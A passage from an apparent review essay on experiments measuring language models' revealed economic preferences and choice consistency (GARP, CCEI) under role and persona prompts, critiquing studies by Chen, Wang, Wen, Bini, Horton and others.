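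All four pairs of estimates are close to a weight of 0.5 and a curvature of 0.5, and a chooser with exactly those values follows a very simple rule. Chen and colleagues give the share of the budget $E$ that the chooser spends on good A as

$$\frac{p_A x_A}{E} = \frac{g}{(p_A/p_B)^r + g}, \qquad r = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad g = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}.$$

A weight of 0.5 makes $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ equal to 1, so $g = 1$. A curvature of 0.5 makes $r = 1$. The share then simplifies to

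$$\frac{1}{p_A/p_B + 1} = \frac{p_B}{p_A + p_B}.$$

The standard prompt didn't state prices, however. It stated returns, and a return is one divided by a price. Writing $m_A = 1/p_A$ and $m_B = 1/p_B$ for the returns gives

$$\frac{p_B}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{m_A}{m_A + m_B}.$$

The chooser divides its points in proportion to the returns in the prompt. If the returns are 0.80 and 0.20, it spends 80 points on the first good and 20 on the second. This requires no knowledge of assets, months, strangers or tomatoes.

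Chen and colleagues don't mention this rule. It is inferred from their estimates, which fit it closely but not exactly. The curvature for time is 0.466 with a standard error of 0.003, so the difference from 0.5 is unlikely to be chance. The sample answers in their appendix are also only roughly proportional. With returns of 0.80 and 0.20, the model gave 80 points to itself and 20 to the stranger, but it put 75 into money today and 70 into meat. It may have followed the rule loosely and rounded to convenient numbers, or followed a related rule such as putting most of the points where the return is higher.

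Following the rule exactly is the same as maximizing $\sqrt{x_A} + \sqrt{x_B}$, so it would produce a perfect score of 1 on any set of budgets, like the investment rules discussed earlier. Rounding could explain some of the imperfect runs.

The rule would also explain why the persona labels had no effect and why choices from different runs were so consistent with each other. If a child and a pensioner both divide points in proportion to the same returns, they will make the same choices. It would also explain why the choices were so similar across the four domains, which is hard to attribute to patience, generosity and a preference for meat.

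GPT-3.5 did choose consistently under the standard wording, so its high score is not wrong, but it could have chosen that way with one line of arithmetic. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, which applies GARP to worms, points out that passing the test neither requires nor proves logical reasoning.

### Preferences over dollars, or a habit with numbers?

The two readings make different predictions when the returns disappear from the question. Suppose the model must choose between 72 dollars now with 2 dollars in a month, and 40 dollars now with 10 in a month. If it really valued dollars by the square-root formula, it would compare

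$$\sqrt{72} + \sqrt{2} \approx 9.9 \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sqrt{40} + \sqrt{10} \approx 9.5$$

and take the 72 and the 2. The exact estimates for time, social choices and food, in place of 0.5 and 0.5, all give the same ranking.

Chen and colleagues put this choice to the model as a comprehension question in the eleven-option condition. In the sample answers they print, it took the 40 and the 10 in all three domains. For money over time, it explained that the extra money later makes "the total reward more attractive", although the total falls from 74 dollars to 50. One answer per domain is weak evidence, but all three conflict with the preferences estimated from the standard wording.

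The model's stated reasons aren't a reliable guide either. Under the standard wording, the reason it gave for splitting the points 80–20 with the stranger was to maximize its own return, but keeping all 100 would have returned more.

### What the rule doesn't explain

The proportional rule can't by itself explain the lower scores under reversed prices. If the model had kept dividing its points in proportion to the numbers it saw, then at prices of 1.25 and 5 points per dollar it would have put 20 points into the first good and 80 into the second, and received 16 dollars of each. These are the choices of the equalizer in the earlier table of investors, who also gets a perfect score.

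Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format the model defaults to phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". That doesn't explain the lower scores by itself either, since always splitting the points or the dollars evenly also scores 1. An even split of points would also give a price correlation of −1, but the values for risk and time are near zero. Roughly equal dollar amounts fit those values better, since their ratio wouldn't depend on prices.

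The model's score falls only if it switches between methods. Suppose that in one round a dollar costs 1 point for the chooser and 2 points for the stranger, and the chooser divides its 100 points in proportion to these prices. Each of them gets 33.33 dollars. In another round, a dollar costs 1.67 points for the chooser and 1 point for the stranger, and the chooser keeps everything and gets 60 dollars. It could have bought itself 60 dollars in the first round for 60 points, and the equal split in the second round for 89. The two choices are therefore inconsistent, and the CCEI is 0.89.

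The sample answers show that the model could vary its choices in this way. With the same budget as before but reversed prices, it put 40 points into money today, kept all 100 points for itself instead of sharing with the stranger, and spent 80 on meat. These come from different domains, so they don't contradict each other, but neither proportional division nor an even split produces all three.

The eleven-option format is easier to reconcile with the rule. The options list amounts of money or food but not the returns, so a model that divides points by the returns cannot apply its rule. Chen and colleagues suspect that it chose the first or last option instead. Here too, always choosing the first would give a perfect score, because the first option always puts everything into the same good. Switching between the first and last options can lower the score a lot. If the two assets return 0.20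 and 0.80, and the model puts everything into the worse one both before and after the returns swap, the CCEI is 0.25.

### No condition without the role

If GPT-3.5 did divide the points in proportion to returns, it could still have done so because of the role. It may have treated a proportional split as the sort of balanced answer a human decision maker would give. The humans in the parallel experiment chose differently, caring more about themselves and treating the four domains differently, but a role prompt can evoke an idea of how people choose that is quite unlike their actual choices. The rule may equally have been the default Assistant's way of handling any question with two numbers and 100 points.

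Chen and colleagues would have needed a condition without the role to choose between these explanations. If the model had made the same choices without the role, the role would have contributed little. A change in the estimates, even with the score still near 1, would have shown that the role affected the preferences. Many refusals would have suggested that the role mainly got the model to answer.

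The original prompt also combined the role with the pressure to answer, but an experimenter can easily require a number in every round without telling the model that it is human. The reason given in the footnote therefore justifies the pressure better than it justifies the role.

The later study by Wang and colleagues doesn't fill this gap. They describe their baseline as having no specific persona, but its system message still begins with "I want you to act as a human decision maker", so it is further from measuring default choices than their description suggests. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes closer by measuring the preferences a model reveals when its instructions leave the tradeoff open.

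A version of the 2023 experiment without the role would also need neutral wording in place of "the decision maker has 100 points" and both ways of stating prices. If the model still divided its points according to the returns and became erratic when the prices were inverted, the best explanation would be a numerical habit that doesn't depend on the role. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function. The 2023 results fit that advice, since the model's choices stopped being consistent when 0.80 dollars a point was rewritten as 1.25 points a dollar.

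## Experiments that change the role and keep the task

Later studies changed the role more drastically than Chen and colleagues did. One added occupations such as mathematician, another turned the model into a biotechnology expert, and a third compared two investor roles with a prompt that contained no role. The occupations made no difference to consistency, the biotechnology expert scored far worse than chance, and an instruction to be rational helped only a little. Some of the figures behind these results can't be right, and the rest are easier to reconcile than they seem.

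### Fourteen labels and no change in the score

Wang and colleagues gave two of the 2023 budget tasks, on risk and on sharing with a stranger, to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered 25 rounds one at a time and could see its earlier answers. It completed 100 runs in every condition.

Eight conditions used the 2023 labels for sex, age, ethnicity and education. The other six replaced "human decision maker" with an occupation and listed its duties. The mathematician's duties, for example, included writing research reports and deciphering encryption systems.

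Testing the 14 labels on two tasks and four models gave 112 comparisons with the baseline, none of which showed a significant change in the CCEI. The table lists the baseline scores next to those from two format changes that kept the role the same.

| Model and task | Baseline | All 25 questions in one prompt | List of 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
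| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The labels didn't move the scores, but the format columns show that the small models' scores could move a long way. Qwen's score on risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739 when all the questions came at once. The null result is therefore more informative than it would be if nothing moved the scores.

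Qwen also got worse when the experimenters multiplied every return by the same number. Its risk score was 0.932 at ten times the original stakes, 0.899 at a hundred times and 0.802 at a thousand times. Trouble with large numbers is a more likely explanation than caution about larger stakes, because an investor who was equally cautious in every round would still be consistent.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek already scored 1.000 on risk, so their scores could only stay the same or fall, and they didn't fall. For these two models, the experiment shows that the labels did no harm, but it can't show whether the mathematician label would make them more consistent than the child label. Llama had the most room to improve, and no label helped it significantly. However, the experiment could have missed a small effect on Llama. Wang and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of 0.01, using the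 spread of scores in the 2023 experiment, and a model that averages 0.953 probably varies more than one that averages 0.998.

In the baseline and under every label, the risk prompt also told the model to find solutions that "maximize your payoff", which may have masked the effect of the labels. Putting all 100 points into the better-paying asset maximizes the average payoff, and this rule always scores 1. If the model took the instruction literally as both the child and the mathematician, it would have made identical choices in both roles.

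GPT-4o also scored well without that instruction. When the experimenters dropped the payment rule and asked for the solutions "that you like most", its risk score fell by only 0.004. The social task used this softer wording from the start, which left more room for the labels to affect choices, yet the scores still didn't change with the label. The social result is therefore better evidence that consistency did not depend on the role the model was playing.

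It is still a comparison between roles, though, because the baseline also told the model to act as a human decision maker.

### The same labels changed choices in games

Wang and colleagues used four games to study preferences. In the dictator game, the model divides $100 with another player who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the division and leave both with nothing. The model played each side of this game in separate runs. In the public goods game, it decides how much to pay into a shared project. In the bomb risk game, it chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a dollar for each, or nothing if one of them contains the bomb.

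The labels significantly changed the choices in 100 of 280 comparisons (35.7%). The share was highest for the player who responds to an offer in the ultimatum game (51.8%) and lowest in the public goods game (12.5%). Occupations had a significant effect in 48.3% of comparisons, and labels such as "elderly" or "female" in 26.3%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that personas affect preferences but not rationality. That may well be true, but the games and the budget tasks differ in their baselines as well as in what they measure. The system message in the games was normally "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the model's default. Adding a label in the games therefore moved the model from its default into a role, whereas in the budget tasks it replaced one role with another. If much of the effect comes from having any role at all, that part would appear in the games but not in the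 budget tasks. This is a realistic possibility, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which male and female labels shifted a model's answers in the same direction.

The gap between occupations and other labels has a similar problem. The prompt for an elderly player still used the phrase "a helpful elderly assistant", but the mathematician's prompt dropped the words "helpful" and "assistant" and added a list of duties. Any of these changes might have affected the choices, regardless of what the model has learned about mathematicians.

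The 35.7% figure also measures how often changes were statistically significant, not how large they were. Without a label, GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 in every dictator game and accepted offers as low as $1 in every ultimatum game. Because these baselines never varied, even a small shift could be significant.

A label could change how generous the model is without making it less consistent, which would reconcile the results of the games and the budget tasks. Suppose a label makes the model keep $60 in the dictator game instead of $50. If the model also keeps 60 of its 100 points in every round of the budget task, its CCEI will be 1, the same as with an even split. The budget runs under each label could confirm this explanation, but Wang and colleagues compare only the runs' scores and leave out the amounts chosen.

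### Expert roles that scored below random choice

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports that choices were much less consistent under expert roles. The experiment used o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. A "basic" agent, a biotechnology expert and an economist each divided 100 points between two products in 100 runs of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on o1-mini, and the experts got their specialities from the prompt, although the article sometimes describes them as specially trained models.

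Wen compares the agents with people and with GPT, using figures attributed to the 2023 experiment.

| Chooser | GARP violations | Average CCEI | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 0.960 | −0.750 |
| GPT | 3 | 0.873 | −0.685 |
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 | −0.459 |
| Basic agent (new) | 70 | 0.850 | −0.770 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 | −0.175 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 | −0.369 |

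Wen attributes the low scores to a "rationality shift", in which an expert pursues professional goals such as biosafety and neglects economic consistency. Andrews repeats the finding without reservation, as evidence that expert roles substantially reduce compliance with GARP, but there are good reasons to be more cautious.

The expert scores are too low to come from distraction alone. Random choosers averaged about 0.72 on the social budgets of 2023, so an economist who ignored the prices and picked at random should have scored far above 0.298. A score this low requires systematic errors, such as repeatedly putting everything into the more expensive product.

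Even that strategy can't push the CCEI below 0.10 on the budgets in the 2023 experiment. A point bought between 0.10 and 1 unit of each good, so the price of a good could differ between rounds by a factor of ten at most. A bundle that uses the whole budget in one round must therefore cost at least a tenth of the budget in every other round. If a budget shrinks to less than a tenth of its size, it can't cover the bundle from any other round, so no contradictions can remain. The biotechnology expert's average of 0.127 is barely above the minimum.

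The number of violations makes this average even harder to believe. If 88 of the expert's runs violated GARP, the other 12 must have scored 1 each. Those 12 runs contribute 0.12 to the average, which leaves 0.007 for the other 88, so they would have to average about 0.008 each. Wen doesn't give the range of prices, so the minimum of 0.10 may not apply exactly, but scores this close to zero would require enormous price differences. A calculation error, or unusable answers counted as zeros, seems more likely. The task also let agents answer with either quantities or shares of the budget, which would be easy to mix up.

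The rank correlations don't fit the scores either. Wen describes them as measuring agreement with human choices, but the figure for people is −0.750, which makes no sense as people's agreement with themselves. It looks like the price correlation from 2023. If so, the biotechnology expert tended to buy slightly less of a product as its price rose, whereas an expert who kept choosing the more expensive product would have a positive correlation.

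The comparison with the control agents doesn't help either. The basic agent, which had no speciality, apparently violated GARP in 99 of 100 runs, more than the biotechnology expert. Its average was 0.916, so most of its contradictions were probably small. The new basic agent had fewer violations, 70, but a lower average. Wen doesn't explain what was new about it, so it's unclear how much the results vary without a speciality.

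The figures for GPT don't match their supposed source. Under the standard wording, Chen and colleagues' averages were all at least 0.997, and every domain had more than 3 imperfect runs. If the 3 in the table is the number of runs with violations, the table's figures are also inconsistent with each other. The other 97 runs would have scored 1, so the average would be at least 0.97, but the table gives 0.873.

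Wen's explanation, which models an expert as maximizing a weighted sum of a professional goal and a general one, is also incomplete. A biosafety expert who always gives safety the same heavy weight has a single utility function and would satisfy GARP. Expertise would lower the score only if the weights changed from round to round, and Wen's model includes no reason for them to change.

An expert role might still disrupt a model's choices, perhaps by drawing its attention away from the prices. To show this, a study would first have to check that the agents could do the task. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, run such a check before interpreting any answers, and exclude models that lack the necessary skills or answer too erratically. The biotechnology expert would probably have failed this check. However, Wang and colleagues tested occupations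 with detailed lists of professional duties and found no significant effect on consistency, although they used different models.

### Telling a model to be a rational investor

Bini and colleagues included a baseline prompt with no role, which the budget studies lacked. It contained instructions to consider some scenarios and answer in a fixed format. For the other conditions, they added one sentence before these instructions, either the rational-investor instruction quoted earlier or a request to answer as "a real-world retail investor who makes economic and financial decisions".

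Twelve models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, such as how to judge probabilities from a small sample. Each model answered each question 100 times.

One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and must choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, it has received $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who cares only about final wealth should make the same choice both times. Most people take the sure gain in the first part but gamble in the second.

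Bini and colleagues counted an answer as rational only if the model took the safe option in both parts. A model that gambled both times would be just as consistent, but they classified it as "other". For this question, "rational" therefore means consistent and risk-averse. This is stricter than GARP, which allows any attitude to risk, so their percentages can't be read as changes in a CCEI.

The table shows how much each role changed the share of rational answers, in percentage points. For comparison, it also shows the differences between newer and older models and between larger and smaller ones.

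| Comparison | Preference questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rational investor instead of no role | +4.3 | +3.3 |
| Retail investor instead of no role | −3.9 | −0.2 |
| Newer model instead of older | −23.1 | +40.9 |
| Larger model instead of smaller | −33.1 | +23.9 |

Both roles moved the preference answers slightly in the expected direction. A gain of 4.3 points is about one extra rational answer in every 23. The choice of model mattered five to eight times as much as the role. The larger and newer models gave fewer rational answers about preferences because they more often answered as people typically do.

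The effects on preferences were significant at the 5% level. The rational investor's effect on beliefs was significant only at the 10% level, and the retail investor had no detectable effect on beliefs. The standard errors are clustered by question, and with only six questions such errors tend to be too small, so even the preference results are less certain than they appear.

Although the retail investor label doesn't describe how to choose, it reduced rational answers by 3.9 points. Typically human answers rose by only 1.5 points, which is within the range of chance, so the label didn't clearly make the models more like real investors.

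### What a rationality instruction measures

A model can only benefit from the instruction to be rational if it both follows the instruction and knows how to apply the theory. Let $r$ be the share of rational answers without a role, $a$ the chance that the model obeys, and $k$ the chance that it then gets the answer right. If the instruction never spoils an answer that was already rational, the new share is

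$$r + (1-r)\,a\,k.$$

Without a role, the four large, newer models gave rational answers to about 25% of the preference questions on average. From that baseline, a rise of 4.3 points means that $a \times k$ is about 0.06. A model could produce this rise by always obeying but applying the theory correctly 6% of the time, or by having perfect command of the theory but obeying 6% of the time. The share of rational answers can't be used to distinguish these cases, and neither would be much evidence of what the model prefers.

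Skill matters for consistency in other settings too. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which language models often violated the axioms of expected utility, but did substantially better when they reasoned at greater length before answering. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* found no correlation between people's consistency in supermarket shopping and their consistency in a risk experiment, and suggests treating consistency as a "multidimensional skill set". If people's skill at choosing consistently can vary by task, a role prompt may also help a model in some tasks but not others.

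Bini and colleagues tried telling the models how to work out a rational answer. On three questions about attitudes to risk, they followed the rational-investor sentence with the four-step calculation described earlier and asked the model to show its steps. This did not help. Rational answers were 9.9 points less common than with the sentence alone, though the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The models could handle harder reasoning elsewhere. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave mostly rational answers to eight of the ten belief questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on all ten. Not knowing the method was therefore probably not the main obstacle.

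The researchers also tried replacing the four steps with a summary of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people depart from expected utility. They explained, for instance, that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and ended by telling the model that, as a rational investor, it should avoid these mistakes. Rational answers fell by 28.7 points compared with the role sentence alone, and typically human answers rose by 20.4 points.

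Bini and colleagues suspect information overload. A detailed description of human choices may also have prompted the models to reproduce those choices, despite the warning at the end. The role sentence stayed the same, and on these three questions it had added 4.0 points on its own, so the text after it moved the answers about seven times as far.

### Did the role make the models think differently?

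The researchers also looked for the mechanism behind the small effects. Each answer had to include a confidence level and a label for the reasoning as intuitive (A) or analytical (B). The rational-investor sentence raised the share of highly confident answers by 6.6 points and the share marked as analytical by 11.4 points. The retail-investor sentence lowered these shares by 6.0 and 8.0 points.

When Bini and colleagues controlled for confidence and reasoning type, the effect of the rational investor role on preference answers fell from 4.3 points to 0.07, and the effect of the retail investor role shrank from −3.9 points to −0.5. They take this as evidence that the roles work by changing the models' confidence and reasoning.

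The answer format makes this hard to accept. The template listed the choice first, then the confidence level, a brief explanation and the reasoning type. Language models write their answers in order, so a model that followed the template chose before it described its reasoning. A model that has just given the textbook answer may well label its reasoning analytical, whatever led to the choice. The role might have made the models calculate more, or the choice might have determined the reported reasoning type. Asking for the calculation before the choice would give better evidence.

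### Why a small effect counts against the role explaining everything

Prompts to act as a rational investor and as an ordinary retail investor produced shares of rational answers that differed by only about 8 points on preference questions designed to expose human biases. If a model had no tendencies of its own and simply behaved as the character named in the prompt, the two roles should have given very different answers.

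Many of the biases also remained when the models were told directly to use expected utility. Without a role, the four large, newer models gave typically human answers to about 60% of the preference questions. Across all twelve models, the rational-investor sentence reduced such answers by about 4 percentage points. Most of these answers must therefore come from something other than that sentence, presumably the models' training.

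The no-role condition may also contain a role, since the model still answers as its default Assistant. Even then, the Assistant would be the stable part and the investor a superficial addition. This would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that models given a role close to the default took on the work but kept identifying as AI.

A better objection is that an average can hide large changes in opposite directions. The rational-investor sentence might have greatly changed one model's answers and had no effect on another's, or helped with one question and hurt with another. Even if the effect was small throughout, that result applies only to these questions and models. A role has more room to affect choices in a budget task, because many different patterns of choice are equally consistent and the model has to settle on one.

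### Stronger roles and newer models

Some recent experiments found much larger effects, usually with roles that strongly suggest what to choose. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 rich and poor personas in a simulated gambling task, and the two groups' average risk scores differed by more than four standard deviations. The personas clearly changed the choices, but differences measured in standard deviations can look enormous because a model's answers under a single prompt often vary less than the answers of a group of people.

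The study suggests that GPT-4.1 may have absorbed prospect theory from its training text and applied it to each persona, or may have completed stereotypes about rich and poor people. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the difference between personas comes from what the model has learned about such people, so neither gives a reason to treat that difference as GPT-4.1's own attitude to risk.

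A role can also leave too little variation in a model's choices to estimate its preferences. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), models chose between hotel rooms, and one persona was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed this persona so strictly that the researchers could not estimate what it would pay for any feature of a room, because such an estimate needs some choices where the model pays extra and others where it refuses. Always taking the cheapest room is still perfectly consistent. The student persona amounts to an assigned preference, and the problem did not arise with the business traveller.

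The models tested by Abels and colleagues in 2026 also followed explicit preferences closely when those preferences were extreme. Across the games, the estimated weight on the partner's money averaged 0.05 when the prompt told the models to care only about their own money, and 0.93 when it told them to care only about their partner's. They responded less to finer distinctions. Prompts meant to give material payoffs a weight of one-third and one-half produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Total selfishness is apparently much easier for the models to follow than a particular balance.

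Acting for a described person does not guarantee consistency, either. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate how much someone would pay for various items. If the person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, $20 should compensate them for swapping the first for the second. The models' answers to such questions were too inconsistent for a single utility function to summarize. A model that scores well on dividing 100 points between two goods may therefore not score well on other questions about the same person.

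Recent models can also lose a budgeting skill when only the setting changes. In *AllocBench* (2026), a model has a limited number of commitments and does best by saving them for types of item that recur. When the items were coloured draws, all four frontier models waited for evidence of a recurring type more than 70% of the time. When the same kind of decision was about writing reusable tools, they focused on the current problem, and in the most realistic version all four failed to budget well, although they had not been given a new role. A role prompt that moves a budget task into a laboratory or onto a trading floor could have a similar effect through the setting, so an experiment would have to vary the setting and the role separately.

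No published budget experiment seems to assign a model the role of "rational consumer" or *homo economicus*. The closest match is the rational investor in Bini and colleagues' study, but its questions were not budget tasks. No one appears to have repeated the label experiment on current models with a no-role condition. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* leaves open whether a model's default preference in portfolio choices would persist if the prompt gave it a fuller mandate.

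## Simulated human subjects with assigned preferences

Researchers can use a language model to study how people choose without studying the model's own preferences, as Horton and colleagues do. Economists often reason about *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues their goals rationally. They give this person tastes, money and information, then deduce what the person would do in some situation. With *homo silicus*, the language-model counterpart, researchers specify these traits and resources in a prompt and run the model to see what it chooses. The first version of the study, from 2023, used GPT-3, and a February 2026 revision uses dozens of later models.

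Horton and colleagues state in a footnote that they use language models "as tools to understand humans", and that studying the models' own behaviour is a separate line of research. So they don't present an agent's choices as evidence of the underlying model's preferences, or as established facts about people. They mainly recommend simulations as cheap pilots, which can show whether a question's wording matters or which experiment is worth paying for. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar approach called "simulate-then-validate". Horton advises Anthropic, and all three economists have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs simulations of this kind.

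### Three ways to divide money

The dictator games in the study come from a 2002 experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. Person B chooses between two fixed pairs of payments to herself and Person A. In one game, "Left" gives A 400 and B 600, while "Right" gives A 700 and B 300. B should take Left if she cares only about her own money or if she wants the smallest gap between the players. If she cares only about the total, she has no reason to prefer either, since both add up to 1,000.

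GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama-3-70B and a DeepSeek model each played six such games 100 times under each of the three "care only" instructions (fairness, total payoff or own payoff). The models almost always chose the option that fitted the instruction. The exceptions included a game in which the equal option leaves both players with nothing, where Llama and DeepSeek didn't choose that option when told to care only about fairness.

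When the models played without an assigned preference, Llama tended to choose selfishly, while the other three leaned toward the larger total payoff. None of them chose much like the people in the original experiment. In one game, 52% of people took an equal split of 400 each over a larger total.

Horton and colleagues then mixed the three types of agent to imitate a human population. For each type, they listed the share of agents choosing Left in each of the six games. Writing these lists as $v_E$ (efficiency, or total payoff), $v_I$ (dislike of inequality) and $v_S$ (self-interest), they looked for the population shares $w$ that minimize

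$$\left\lVert w_E v_E + w_I v_I + w_S v_S - v_{\text{people}} \right\rVert^2.$$

They tested the resulting mixtures on two-stage games, in which A first decides whether to let B choose. The average squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for the models with no endowment. Based on the square roots of these errors, the typical gap between simulated and human shares fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31, which is a clear improvement but still far from accurate.

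### Snow shovels and political labels

The second experiment assigns the model a political outlook, and the model must infer what that outlook implies. In a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people read about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from \$15 to \$20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair.

Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of six political labels, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", and asked it to rate the fairness of a price increase to \$16, \$20, \$40 or \$100. They collected 2,400 answers, 100 for each combination of label and price. The socialist and leftist agents rated the increases as unfair or very unfair, while the conservative and libertarian agents were more accepting. Larger increases generally got worse ratings.

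They repeated the experiment in ten other languages, with ten new stories (such as a bakery raising its prices before a holiday), and with ten stories that GPT-4 wrote to make the agents answer differently. The left-to-right pattern mostly held, although in translation the liberal agents were more accepting than the moderates. The new stories are a useful check, but GPT-4 may not be very good at finding cases that would change its own answers.

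Changing the political label, a single word of the role, affected fairness ratings about as much as adding \$84 to the price of a shovel. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair), translated socialist agents rated price increases 0.60 points lower than moderates did. Across the four versions of the experiment, each extra dollar lowered the rating by 0.004 to 0.009 points, so raising the price from \$16 to \$100 would lower it by about 0.3 to 0.8 points.

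The 1986 study didn't report its participants' politics, so there is no human data to compare with these differences between labels. Because every condition in the experiment included a political label, the results also can't show how GPT-4 would rate the store without one.

### Being like people and being consistent

Horton and colleagues judge an agent by how well it matches people, whereas GARP and the CCEI assess only whether its choices are consistent with each other, so an agent can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

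In the game where 52% of people chose the equal split, an agent that chose it at random 52% of the time would match the human share. If asked twice, however, it would give different answers about half the time (2 × 0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 0.50). A hundred agents, of which 52 always choose the equal split and 48 never do, would match the human share equally well, and none would ever change its answer. The aggregate fit can't distinguish these cases. A purely selfish agent is perfectly consistent but a poor model of most people.

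Simulating people accurately sometimes requires making inconsistent choices. In another of their experiments, agents with assigned views on road safety divided a budget between cars and highways. The options stayed the same, but the prompt described a different one as the current policy each time. Someone with stable preferences over budgets should ignore this, but people often favour whatever is already in place. The models did too, which made them good simulations of people but inconsistent in their choices. Calling an option the current policy multiplied the odds of choosing it by an estimated factor of about 1.4 for GPT-4o and 2.5 for GPT-4.

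Budget tasks involve the same conflict. Most of the people in Aguiar and Kashaev's laboratory data violated GARP, so an agent that scored 1 every time would be a poor simulation of them. In the role of a "human decision maker", GPT-3.5 scored near-perfectly, higher than the people it was supposed to resemble, so the role did not make it more lifelike in this respect.

### Has the model already read the experiment?

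A model can reproduce people's choices by repeating records of them from its training data. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. Telling it to ignore information from after each bill was introduced only reduced the number to 330. The training data probably includes published experiments too, so a simulation that reproduces a famous result may fail to predict the result of a new experiment.

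Horton and colleagues reply that their models with no endowment chose quite differently from the people in the 2002 experiment, even though the training data almost certainly included it. They also argue that remembering a theory is useful if the theory is right, and compare a good model to a student who has learned what an equilibrium is and can find one in an unfamiliar game.

This is a good answer to the objection that the models simply recited the results of the dictator games. It is a weaker answer for the snow shovel scenario, where a model needs only to have read that socialists distrust markets. That knowledge may help predict how socialists answer, but it came from texts about socialists, so the ratings are weak evidence of any attitude GPT-4 itself might have.

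Ludwig and colleagues recommend collecting some human answers and using them to correct the simulated ones. Suppose 60% of simulated subjects call a price unfair, but in a random sample of questions also put to people, the simulated figure is 10 points lower than the human one. The corrected estimate is then 70%. Simulated subjects can therefore add to the information from a small human sample, but they can't replace it.

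A researcher who wants to know what the model prefers cannot make such a correction, because no human answer counts as the right one. Ludwig and colleagues consider treating the model's output as the object of study. The measurement is then correct by definition, but it applies only to one model and one prompt. In their tests, seemingly minor changes to either could reverse the sign of an estimate. A researcher who reports a CCEI as a fact about a model is treating the output this way, and has to show that the result holds when the prompt changes.

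### When one change brings others with it

Experiments change one thing and keep the rest the same. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that this is hard with a simulated person, because the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. They told GPT-4o mini "You, AI, are a customer" and showed it 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. The model's answers for what the customer had paid last time and for the price of a competing product both rose with today's price.

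This distorted the simulated demand. When about 1,000 people answered similar questions, they bought less as prices rose. The simulated customers bought most at mid-range prices and less at low ones, even when the researchers excluded a price of zero.

Adding demographic information to the prompt brought the answers closer to the human ones, but adding a competitor's price didn't help. When the prompt for Coca-Cola included one, the simulated customers bought Coke only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers often don't check competitors' prices, so mentioning one in the prompt gave it far too much weight.

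When Gui and Toubia told models that the price had been drawn at random, errors fell for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also replaced "You, AI, are a customer" with "You, AI, are an expert in predicting customer behavior", so some of the improvement may have come from the change of role. A test that kept the customer role and added only the information about random prices would separate the two effects.

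Horton and colleagues reply that people fill in missing information too. In their simulation of an employer hiring a dishwasher, a minimum wage raised the chosen worker's pay by \$1.31 an hour when the prompt gave no typical wage, and by \$1.98 when it gave a typical wage of \$12. They think a human employer might also guess the typical wage from what applicants ask for, and they treat the problem as one of generalizing from an experiment to other settings. Their reply seems right for beliefs about the market but works less well for the customer's past, since changing today's price can't alter what a real shopper paid last month.

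The objection also applies to budget tasks. If a model takes a high price for meat as a sign of better meat, its choices at different prices concern different goods. A GARP violation could then come from that assumption rather than from unstable tastes.

### Poor substitutes in a simple game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct criticism of simulated subjects. It uses a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive the amount they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is the safe choice. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Among 108 people in the original experiment, the most common choices were 17 and 18.

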